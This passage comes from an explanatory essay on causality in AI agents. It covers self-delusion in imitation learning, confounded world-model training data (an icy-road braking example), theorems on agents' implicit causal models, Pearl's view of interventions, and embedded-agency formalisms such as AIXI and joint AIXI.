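P(a | θ, h) = P(a | h).

The extra factor is then the same for every θ, so it cancels when we rescale, and both rules give the same answer. If the expert had been guessing too, the prize would have been behind her door half the time, and the model would have learned 0.5 from the start. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding result for imitation. Copying can match the expert's performance if there are no unobserved confounders, but is not guaranteed to if there are. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

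One way to meet the condition is to withhold information from the expert. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people demonstrate two maze-like video games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, and a robot task of fitting pegs into holes while a mask hid the shape of the hole. Models that copied these people did better on new tasks than models that copied fully informed people.

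This doesn't measure self-delusion, because the models saw the unmasked pictures in both cases and so knew as much as the informed experts. But it suggests that counterfactual teaching can't teach a model to search for what the expert already knows. If the doors had keyholes, an expert who already knew where the prize was would have no reason to look through them, and a model taught to match her wouldn't look either. Blindfolded experts have to search, so a model can learn how to search from their records.

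### Learning from its own attempts

Without an expert, a model can still learn from records of its own play. Its ignorance guarantees that nothing hidden guided those actions. If half the records come from the expert and half from the model, and nothing marks which are which, the prize is behind the opened door in

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%

of them. As the model's own records take over, the figure falls to 50%.

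Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, and the other five were randomized each time. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on their games learned that the lock opens once someone has set the last switches, and it predicted that the lock would also open after its own guesses.

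The researchers measured the delusion by how far the model's predictions about the lock opening diverged from the true probabilities. Training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced this measure from 1.386 to 0.177. The model's predictions now reflected its uncertainty about the code, but it had not learned how to find the code, and its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

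Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its delusions. If the model writes that the prize is on the left and nobody opens the door, the new record repeats the mistake in the old ones. Retraining helps when the new data also record the outcome, such as what was behind the door.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a model wrongly predicts its own future actions. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, one in eight wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model trained on their games and asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. Its first choice is based on how often random players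 win after a first diamond, although the model itself would go on to choose two more diamonds and win.

Retraining the model on its own winning games also fixes this. The odds of starting with a diamond are 1 to 2 at first and double with each round of retraining, so they are even after the first round and 2 to 1 after the second.

### Do language models do this?

Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer tells it the menu is tacos. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a paper, then reads its own guess back and treats it as established. Both stories are plausible because people who name an author in writing have usually checked. But Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models to future work, and there still seems to be no direct test. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide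 indirect evidence, and most of them use models that are now small or old.

The closest evidence comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model, and either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Each condition used 2,000 questions. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. It never changed its answer when the first one was shown and no advice was given.

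The first answer came from knowledge that Gemma still had, so seeing it should have added nothing. Its effect therefore looks like self-delusion. However, when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, showing it made no significant difference (Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, against 31.3% with the first answer hidden). An agent that properly distinguished acting from observing would be influenced by another model's answer but not by its own, because only the other model's answer is evidence. Ortega's analysis doesn't predict Gemma's results either, since it describes a model that fails to register who produced the answer, whereas Gemma's response depended on the attribution. Kumaran and colleagues suggest a drive for self-consistency as the explanation.

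Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted mistakes in models' histories. On each turn, the model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The more of its earlier answers the researchers had made wrong, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which did almost perfectly with a correct history. The models could see everything they needed to do the sums, so if they inferred anything from their past answers, it was presumably that whoever wrote them was careless, as in the card game.

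Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because their previous reasoning is no longer in the context. Only the first explanation would mean that training on a model's own actions had removed the effect.

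Tests with slot machines give mixed evidence about training models on their own actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), researchers filled a model's history with up to 100 repeats of one action, and the model tended to keep choosing it even when the history showed a better one. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but didn't remove it. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning permanently abandoned the best machine more often than the model they started from. A model that learns from its own actions can therefore stop misreading them but still explore too little.

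The experiment in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the case of the informed expert. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems, either unaided or informed by a correct solution. They then trained one copy of the model on 800 correct unaided answers and another on 800 correct informed ones. In a comparison on 100 problems, the unaided answers used words such as "wait" and "perhaps" about 180 times on average, and the informed answers about nine times. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the original model scored 54.8%, the copy trained on unaided answers 51.0%, and the copy trained on informed answers 20.2%.

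The second copy had learned to imitate a writer who already knows the answer. It may also have learned to treat its own unsupported steps as evidence, as self-delusion would imply, but shorter answers with less checking could explain the fall on their own.

A further experiment supports the second explanation. Kim and colleagues let the model write its own attempts while a copy that could see the solution acted as teacher, supplying its own probabilities for each next token. This is close to counterfactual teaching, which should prevent self-delusion, yet the model's AIME score still fell by about 40%. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that the same hidden information can harm models trained to reason at length and help those trained mainly to follow instructions.

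A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a language model on records of experts who knew a fact hidden from the model, let the model take an action, and then ask it how likely the fact is to be true. They could compare its answer with how often the fact is true, and with the answer it gives when an expert took the same action.

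## When does a world model predict what acting would do?

Self-delusion arises when a model draws an action from its own predictions and then treats that action as evidence. Using separate programs to predict observations and choose actions might avoid this. The world model takes an action as input and predicts only what the agent will observe next, and the planner compares actions by trying each one in the model.

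*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) defines an action-conditioned world model as one that gives

P(next observation | history, action),

where the history contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. Engineers train it on records of somebody acting, such as people driving cars or operating robot arms. Each example consists of a history h, the action a that came next and the observation o that followed. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss,

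−log P(o | h, a).

With enough data, the model's predictions match how often each observation followed each action in the records.

A planner can't use a model that doesn't receive the action as input, because the model's predictions average over whatever people usually did. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that such a model has a minimum average error that training can't remove, equal to the information that the choice of action carries about the outcome. But supplying the action isn't enough, because the model still learns an observational distribution, and the planner needs the interventional one, P(o | h, do(a)).

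### The icy road

Suppose a company trains a world model on records of human drivers. Half the roads are icy. The drivers can see the ice, but the car's sensors can't, so the records don't mention it. Drivers brake early on 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones, and they skid this often (the numbers are invented):

| | Brake early | Don't brake early |
|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 20% | 40% |
| Dry road | 2% | 4% |

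Braking early halves the risk on both kinds of road. But 90% of early braking happens on ice, and 90% of the drives without it happen on dry roads, so the records give

P(skid | brake) = 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 18.2%,

P(skid | don't brake) = 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 7.6%.

If something other than the ice decides whether the car brakes, then half of the roads are icy in either case:

P(skid | do(brake)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 11%,

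P(skid | do(don't brake)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 22%.

A planner that uses the recorded figures to avoid skids will never brake early. Its car will skid on 22% of roads, compared with 12.9% for the human drivers and 11% for a car that always brakes early. Testing the model on more records from the same drivers won't reveal the fault, because its predictions fit those records perfectly.

Imitation does badly here too. Some robot controllers, called world-action models, first predict a likely future and then work out which action would go with it. Yu proves that, under ideal training on the same records, such a controller chooses each action as often as one that copies the drivers directly. On this road, both would brake early half the time, as often as the human drivers, but without knowing where the ice was, and would skid on 16.5% of roads.

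### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is to record whether the road was icy. The model can then learn the four figures in the table, and averaging them using the true share of icy roads gives the overall effect of braking.

*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves a general version for robots that handle objects. The observational and interventional predictions agree if whoever chose the recorded actions used only information in the record, apart from pure chance. The same condition rules out self-delusion.

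The condition doesn't require the model to observe everything. Yang and colleagues stress that people often confuse partial observability with confounding. If the human drivers couldn't see the ice either, they would brake equally often on icy and dry roads, and the records would show the correct 11% and 22%, although the ice would still make each skid hard to predict. The condition also holds if an unrecorded mood makes some drivers brake early, as long as the mood doesn't affect skidding in any other way.

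The company could also decide when to brake by flipping a coin, which makes braking independent of the ice even if nobody records the ice. Or the car could gather its own data, since a controller that chooses actions using only information it records meets the condition automatically. The condition would fail if a separate safety system braked whenever it detected the wheels slipping and nobody logged that signal.

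All these remedies also need coverage, which means the data must include the actions the planner will consider, in the situations where it will consider them. If drivers always braked early on ice, the 40% cell of the table would be empty even if the ice were recorded. An agent that gathers its own data can have the same problem. The planner that never brakes will soon discover that its true skid rate is 22%. Because this is higher than its mistaken estimate of 18.2% for braking, it will try braking and find that the rate is 11%. If its mistaken estimate for braking had been 25%, it would have had no reason to try.

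Yu shows that hidden influences and missing actions can each, on their own, make two different worlds produce identical records. For example, the drivers' records would look the same in a world without ice where early braking made cars skid, and in that world the planner would be right never to brake. No method of learning from the records alone can choose correctly in both worlds. Yu also constructs a set of two-action environments in which every such method must sometimes do worse than the best policy, while a single well-chosen intervention is enough to avoid any loss. Because skidding on the icy road is partly chance, one trial there wouldn't be enough to tell the two worlds apart, but a few hundred would.

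In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of poor coverage. In one training task, Push-T, an agent must push a T-shaped block to a target. Experts who are far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a model can predict their next position quite well while ignoring the action it receives. When the researchers changed only the action, the models' predictions changed least where the experts' behaviour was most predictable.

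They then gave the models new goals, such as avoiding the block, that required familiar positions and movements in unfamiliar combinations. Models that worked from images often failed. Models that received the exact positions of everything still planned well when the agent only had to move through free space, but they did worse when it had to handle objects. Their prediction errors in those tasks often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand, so recognizing what is in the image isn't the only difficulty.

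Developers increasingly train world models on videos of people, which come without a record of the actions, so another program has to guess them. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that any claim about interventions then depends on that program too. The videos also leave out much of what the person knew, such as how heavy a cup felt.

### Are action inputs causal by construction?

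Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much the action input achieves. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026), the main contrast is with language models, which learn from text that other people wrote. A world model computes the next state from the current state and an action,

next state = f(state, action),

and Alaswad and colleagues argue that this matches Pearl's do-operator. They write that the match is "present by construction rather than by emergence."

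*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. In its example, a car turning left across traffic can wait, creep forward or accelerate. Other drivers respond differently to each choice, and a record shows only how they responded to what the car actually did. The paper therefore holds that a model doesn't establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took just by accepting that action as input, and that claims about such responses need explicit causal assumptions.

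In *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence*, Yu and Inamura (2026) partly agree with each side. They think standard world models learn observational distributions, but define any action the agent carries out as an intervention.

The icy road example suggests that whether a world model predicts what acting would do depends mostly on its training data. Suppose we trained two copies of the same network, the first on the human drivers' records and the second on records in which a coin decided when to brake. Both would compute f(state, action), so a planner could enter a proposed action into either, but the first would predict an 18.2% chance of skidding after early braking and the second 11%. Alaswad and colleagues acknowledge that a world model trained only on passive data may learn spurious correlations. Yu and Inamura's definition is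 reasonable for a car that now chooses for itself, but calling its braking an intervention doesn't correct a model that learned from other drivers.

### Causal models against predictive ones

If hidden influences are the problem, a model with the right causal structure should have the biggest advantage where those influences are strongest. Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a result of this kind. Using even the best possible observational model to predict interventions adds a squared error at least as large as the square of the gap between the observational and interventional predictions. In the icy-road example, the extra error is (0.182 − 0.11)², or about 0.005, for braking early and about 0.021 for not braking.

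Song and Cai also ran a simulation in which they varied the strength of a hidden influence. With no hidden influence, the observational model's squared error was 0.043, and that of a model given the true causal graph was 0.040. At full strength, the observational model's error rose to 16.309, about 379 times as large, while the causal model's was still about 0.040. The simulation confirms the mathematics, but the causal model didn't have to learn the graph.

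Song and Cai's tests with language-model agents are harder to interpret. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents completed 49.55% of tasks with their causal method and 37.31% with an ordinary sequence-based world model. But agents with no world model completed 41.79%, and agents given the true causal structure completed only 42.54%. In a customer-service test, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised the success rate of agents with the true structure from 45% to 75%, without adding any causal information. So the gains depend heavily on how the prompt presents the information.

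Causal structure can also help where there is no confounding. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, trained models on simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables. On half of the steps, the program set a randomly chosen variable to a random value, so an ordinary predictive model could learn the right interventional distribution. The causal model instead learned a separate mechanism for each variable, and an action replaced the mechanism of the variable it set. A planner then used each model to reject dangerous actions. The table shows its excess safety violations on a scale where 0 is the rate for a planner that knows the true system and 1 is the rate for a planner that ignores the effects of actions:

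| | Causal model | Best predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, one set at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, two set at once | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, one set at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The first difference is within the noise. The second is clearer. Causal structure should help there, because no model had seen two variables set at once during training, and a model that has learned each mechanism separately can combine them.

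These results depended on giving the model the right variables. When it had to construct its own, its score in the first test worsened to 0.68, because changing one of them didn't correspond to changing the intended variable in the system. Madapathi concludes that the choice of variables matters more than an explicit do-operator. Madapathi also withdraws an earlier version's claim that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold. That model had learned a graph with no arrows, and the test only checked whether models could handle values outside the range they had trained on.

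Simulators offer another way to teach a model what actions do. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) saved the complete state of a simulator and ran it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Any difference between the two futures must be due to the action. They trained a model to predict this difference and compared it with one that received the same simulated futures as separate examples. The paired training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% in the model's internal representation, and by 13.5% for physical effects in a test with natural sequences of actions. Models trained this way from scratch were worse at predicting what would happen overall, but adding the paired training to an existing model avoided this problem.

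Nobody can rerun the real world from a saved state, which limits what we can learn from even a perfect interventional model. On ice, 40% of cars skid if they don't brake early and 20% skid if they do. Braking early might save half of the cars that would have skidded and harm none, or it might save all of them and make a different 20% of cars skid. No experiment in which each car either brakes early or doesn't can distinguish these possibilities. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, such data determine the average effect of an action but not how often it does harm. To estimate that frequency, their own model relies on assumptions about the physics that two alternative futures share.

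### Must a capable agent have a causal model?

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt argued in 2024 that an agent which copes well enough with changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, even if its designers did not build one in. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces their theorem with a thermostat. If somebody connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will respond to a cold room by making the room colder. To keep working after every such rewiring, a device would need to track what each mechanism does.

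The theorem represents the agent's situation as a causal graph with an added node for the agent's decision and one or more for utility, the score the agent tries to maximize. Experimenters intervene on the environment, for instance by fixing a variable or hiding some of the agent's observations. They tell the agent which intervention they made, and it responds with a policy. The agent's regret is how much less utility its policy achieves than the best possible policy would.

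Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero under every such intervention, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence utility. If the regret is at most δ, the policies determine an approximate causal model, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Take the barometer again, with a storm following low pressure 80% of the time. An agent decides whether to cancel a boat trip, and its utility makes cancelling worthwhile if the chance of a storm is at least 20%. Experimenters announce that they will prevent any storm with probability α and otherwise lower the air pressure. Let r be the probability of a storm if they lower the pressure. The agent should cancel when

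(1 − α) × r ≥ 0.20.

If the agent stops cancelling once α passes 0.75, its estimate r must be 0.20/0.25, or 80%, so the experimenters can learn the estimate from its choices without asking for it.

The experimenters can then repeat the test, pushing the barometer needle down instead of lowering the pressure. An agent that distinguishes seeing from doing will use the 31% figure and stop cancelling at an α of about 0.35. An agent that treats the lowered needle as a sign of low pressure will keep cancelling until 0.75, incurring regret. With enough tests of this kind, they can reconstruct the whole graph.

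The theorem makes substantial assumptions. The experimenters must know the agent's utility, and the agent must know which intervention is in force. The theorem covers "almost all" environments, excluding those with exact ties or influences that cancel out. The agent's decision must not change the variables that its score depends on. This is true of cancelling a boat trip, which doesn't affect the weather, but not of braking, which affects whether a car skids, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the car. The method also requires the agent's exact policy under each intervention. Levine lists the case where only a limited number of actions are sampled as an open problem.

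The theorem shows only that someone could work out a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not how the agent stores it. The agent could use an enormous table listing the best policy for every intervention, with nothing in it that looks like a causal graph. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent learned, so the agent could have learned from other people's experiments.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and David Abel proved a related result for agents whose decisions do change the world. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps, one can work out from its policy how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Roughly, one lets the agent choose between the goal of having an action lead to a particular state at most k times in n attempts and the goal of having it do so more than k times. The two goals begin with different moves, so the agent's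 first move shows which it chose. The value of k at which it switches goals shows how often it expects the action to lead to that state. The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail, so quadrupling the number of attempts halves it.

This theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment, so there are no hidden confounders and the observational and interventional probabilities agree. The theorem explains why general agents need predictive models, but because of this assumption it doesn't show that an agent trained on the human drivers' records would have avoided their misleading figures.

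### Whose actions and whose variables?

Perspectivalists can point out that these causal models all depend on the agent in some way. For example, suppose two cars have both learned from properly randomised trials, but only one has a sensor that detects ice. The car without the sensor learns that early braking reduces the risk of a skid from 22% to 11%. The car with the sensor learns that early braking reduces the risk from 40% to 20% on ice and from 4% to 2% on dry roads.

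On an icy road the two cars predict different risks after braking, 11% and 20%, and neither prediction is wrong. The cars may also be right to act differently. Suppose braking early causes a delay that is worth accepting only if the braking reduces the risk by more than five percentage points. The car without the sensor should always brake early, because doing so reduces its risk by eleven points on average. The car with the sensor should brake early only on ice, because on dry roads doing so would reduce its risk by just two points.

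The models also depend on what the agent can do. "Brake early" is a different operation in a car with worn tyres, and a robot that can only push objects will learn different effects from one that can grasp them. The size of an effect also depends on which action it is compared with, so Resani and Shi's numbers would change if they used a different reference action.

The choice of variables can make causal relationships seem to appear and disappear. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a door that is sometimes locked. An agent that can't detect the lock finds that pushing sometimes opens the door and sometimes does nothing. The causal rule seems to change, but the mechanism stays the same and the agent sees only part of it. The paper's agent looks for the hidden condition by intervening where it is most uncertain about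 the causal structure.

Everitt accepts that causal claims depend on a frame of reference in this sense, and compares choosing variables to choosing a frame. But he argues that this doesn't make causation subjective. Each variable needs well-defined procedures for reading and setting it. Once these are fixed, anyone who sets and reads the same variables will find the same probabilities. If a person and a sensor use different procedures to check whether an object is a purple cube, they are measuring different variables, so their results needn't agree.

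This is a good reply, and the two cars support it. Their models don't conflict, because the first car's figures are averages of the second's. The second car, which can see ice, can therefore work out what the first car's figures should be. If only 20% of roads are icy next month, the second car's four figures will still be correct, and it can calculate that the overall risk is now 5.6% with early braking and 11.2% without. The first car will have to learn these numbers from new data. So the second car's perspective is a more detailed view of the same roads.

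A third-arrow theorist can accept all of this, because none of it reverses a causal arrow. Suppose an engineer trains a model to infer from a driver's braking whether the road was icy. Trained on the human drivers' records, the model will correctly give a 90% chance of ice if the driver braked early and 10% otherwise. Trained on records in which a coin flip decided whether to brake early, it will give 50% in both cases. The coin flip removes the correlation between braking and the earlier ice, but not the correlation between braking and later skids. This would be true for both cars, whatever their sensors and brakes.

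Price's stronger claim is that agents with the opposite orientation in time would find causation running the other way, and Everitt's reply doesn't rule this out. In every trial, the coin lands before the car brakes, and the engineers look for skids afterwards. Specifying how a variable is set therefore also specifies a direction in time. Price can say that time-reversed agents would use different operations and get results just as repeatable as ours. Experiments on world models can't test this, because all their robots and simulators act in the same direction in time as the people who built them.

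## What happens when an agent predicts itself as part of the world?

Each causal model so far has left out the source of the intervention, such as the hand that pushed down the barometer needle or the coin flip that determined when the car braked. In a 1996 lecture, *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, Judea Pearl considered a model of the entire universe, which would include the hand and the coin. In such a model, he said, "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

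Pearl was answering Russell's complaint that the equations of physics have no direction. He used a small machine that doubles a number X to get Y, then adds 1 to get Z:

Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1.

If somebody forces Y to be 0, the doubling no longer determines Y, so we replace the first equation with Y = 0. Then Z is 1, and X is whatever it was before. But we can rearrange the original equations as

X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1,

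which describe a machine that works from Z to X. Forcing Y to be 0 now replaces Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z could be anything. The two machines behave identically until somebody interferes, and then they differ in which equation the interference removes. So "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" aren't rival readings of one set of equations. But if the model covers the whole universe, nobody is left outside to remove an equation.

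Scientists avoid the problem by cutting out a piece of the universe to study and treating the rest as background. Pearl illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye, brain and hand. If we study the object in front of the person, the hand's movement causes a ray of light to change its angle. If we study the brain, the ray of light causes the hand to move. Pearl concludes that the piece we choose to study determines what we treat as the cause and what we treat as the effect.

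The hand and the light form a loop, so this example supports perspectivalism less strongly than it seems to. The hand moves, the light changes a moment later, and then the hand moves again. Each way of dividing the scene leaves out half of the loop, and neither reverses a causal arrow. The example does show that an intervention needs a boundary between what is being studied and whatever acts on it.

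### Putting the experimenter back in

In *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, Myrvold takes up Pearl's remark and argues that the difficulty can be solved. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, two complete histories of the world that differ at any time differ at every time. So no two histories match exactly until an experimenter sets a switch and differ only afterwards, though this is how people usually imagine an intervention. If Bob sends Alice a message, the state of the world long before already determined what he would send and what she would receive.

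Myrvold's solution is that a physical theory should allow both a total description, which includes the experimenter and her equipment, and a limited one, which covers only the system she is studying and takes her settings as given from outside. An object left out of one description can be included in another. For example, textbooks often first treat the Sun as a fixed source of gravity acting on a planet, and later as a second body that the planet also pulls. Myrvold requires any good theory to let people switch between the two descriptions without contradiction.

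They can do so because nobody knows the exact state of anything. Before a coin toss, two histories may match in every detail that people can measure and differ only in later decimal places, and then diverge in whether the coin lands heads.

The coin must also be uncorrelated with whatever the experimenter is testing. Myrvold borrows the physicist John Bell's term for a good randomizer, a "forgetting machine". Its output does depend on its initial state, perhaps on whether the millionth decimal place of some quantity is odd or even, but that detail is very unlikely to matter to anything else. In one 2015 experiment, physicists chose their settings by combining three sources of bits, one of which drew on the digits of π, *Doctor Who* and *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. Anyone who thinks the settings were secretly correlated with the photons has to explain how the writing of those scripts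 could have contributed to the correlation.

Myrvold links this forgetting to the way physical systems settle into equilibrium, so his solution seems to rely on thermodynamics in the same way as the third-arrow view. If the laws work in both directions of time, there are also pairs of histories that nearly agree after the toss but differ before it. Something like the Past Hypothesis has to explain why experimenters can ignore these pairs.

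An agent's decision often carries information about what caused it. The decision depends on the agent's goals, training and way of reasoning, and other agents may share all of these. If we treat the decision as set from outside, we lose the information it carries about the rest of the world.

### The player and the game

An embedded agent is part of the world it models. In 2019 the AI alignment researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed the difficulties this creates. The agent needs a model of a world that contains that same model. It has to compare several actions, although it may be a fixed program that will only take one of them. If it can rewrite its own program, it also has to make sure that the new version keeps the old one's goals.

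Most of the mathematical theory of ideal agents avoids these difficulties by keeping the agent outside its world. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares this arrangement to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how she thinks.

Their example of such a player is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a formal ideal of general intelligence. AIXI takes an action, receives a percept (an observation together with a reward), and repeats. It knows nothing at first about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment ν starts with a weight of

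w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A program ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

Let h be the history so far, a the next action and e the next percept. AIXI's prediction ξ is the weighted average of what all the environments predict:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a).

After each percept, AIXI multiplies the weight of every environment by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), so environments that predicted the percept well gain weight. To choose an action, it looks ahead through all possible sequences of actions and percepts, assumes it will also choose well later, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

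Suppose AIXI has only two environments left to consider, with equal weights, and can press a red button or a blue one. Either button gives a reward with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. AIXI expects a reward with probability 0.5 whichever button it presses. If it gets one, the weight of the first environment rises to 0.8. But the choice of button does not change the weights, because each environment takes the action as an input and assigns no probability to it. AIXI therefore always treats its own actions as interventions.

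AIXI's list of environments also leaves out any environment that contains AIXI or another agent like it, because no computer program can carry out AIXI's calculations.

### Making the action count

Wyeth and Hutter study what they call joint AIXI, the most direct way of putting AIXI inside its world. Each hypothesis is now a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. When the agent takes an action, the hypotheses that assigned it a high probability gain weight.

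In the button example, suppose that the generous hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent pressing red, perhaps because the same firm built both the agent and the machine, and that the mean hypothesis gives it 0.1. Then

P(generous | red) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

P(payout | red) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

P(payout | blue) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

Joint AIXI presses red because doing so is favourable evidence about the machine, even though neither hypothesis implies that the colour of the button affects the payout. Evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses actions in this way.

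This is the same calculation that produced self-delusion in the game with two doors, where a model treated its own random choice as an informed expert's. Whether it is a mistake here depends on whether the hypotheses correctly describe how the agent comes to act, and there is reason to doubt that they do. If the agent presses red because of this calculation, it will press red whether the machine is generous or mean, so pressing red is no evidence about the machine.

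Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximizing expected reward, but its hypotheses are programs that can't carry out that calculation. So none of the usual guarantees about learning apply to its predictions of its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether the agent can still learn to predict its percepts.

In one extremely simple environment, every action is 0 or 1 and the percept copies it. AIXI learns this environment whatever the actions are. Copying is one of its hypotheses, with a starting weight of, say, one in a thousand, so the probability AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of percepts can never fall below one in a thousand. That probability is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each percept, so those must approach 1.

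Joint AIXI has no such floor, because each of its hypotheses must also predict the actions. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Hutter and two co-authors to prove that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the copied percepts shrinks to zero, even though a person would quickly notice the pattern.

Joint AIXI does learn to copy if the probabilities it gives to the possible next symbols are normalized, meaning rescaled to add up to 1. Without normalization, they add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing partway through. The normalized predictor learns every environment without randomness, even against adversarial actions. The original failure therefore comes from joint AIXI continuing to assign some probability to there being no next percept, not from it continuing to expect the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter doubted that the positive result extends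 to environments that involve chance, but they had not settled the question.

We can conclude little from the theorem about whether evidential reasoning works in practice. No computer program could generate the troublesome sequences of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. The result does show that when an agent models its actions and percepts together, failing to predict its own actions can also keep it from learning simple facts about the world.

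### A world model with the agent in it

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a theory of agents whose hypotheses can include the agents themselves. Their motivation is a world with many learning agents, where each has to predict others who are busy predicting it. They call a hypothesis about the whole record a universe, written λ. The agent updates its weights twice in each round, first on its action and then on the percept:

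w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a),

where ρ is the weighted average over all universes. AIXI uses only the second step. An earlier design called Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so acting still gives it no news about the world.

The average ρ is a joint model, since it assigns probabilities to both the agent's next action and its next percept. In the basic version of the theory, the agent chooses using only the probability of each percept *given* each action. Ramsey thought a deliberator could have conditional beliefs of this kind without any belief about what she will do. But this agent must give every available action a nonzero probability, because otherwise some of the conditional probabilities would be undefined.

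A simpler version relies more on self-prediction. This agent plans only one step ahead and uses ρ to predict its later actions. As it keeps choosing better actions than ρ predicted, ρ learns to predict this improvement, so the agent comes to choose each step based on a prediction that it will act more capably later.

The main guarantee is that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the actual universe, including the agent, is among its hypotheses and starts with some positive weight. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. The starting weight also limits the total expected error. If the weight is one in a thousand, the expected error over the agent's whole life adds up to at most about ten bits.

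The condition is hard to meet, because the true universe contains an agent whose behaviour depends on its own hypotheses. For example, two players might each keep a list of strategies the other could use. The first player's best reply to the strategies on its list may be missing from the second player's list. Adding it there changes the second player's best reply, which may in turn be missing from the first player's list, and so on.

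Meulemans and colleagues avoid the circularity of self-prediction with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. A program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability, which makes 1 and 0 equally likely.

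Meulemans and colleagues also construct an alternative device that supplies the agent's predictions directly. No computer could run the resulting agents, and they must all share a single oracle. The researchers expect that any practical approximation will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much of the theory would still hold.

### Playing against a copy

An old thought experiment shows what difference the extra update makes. An AI system plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. They can't communicate, and each must cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, the system receives:

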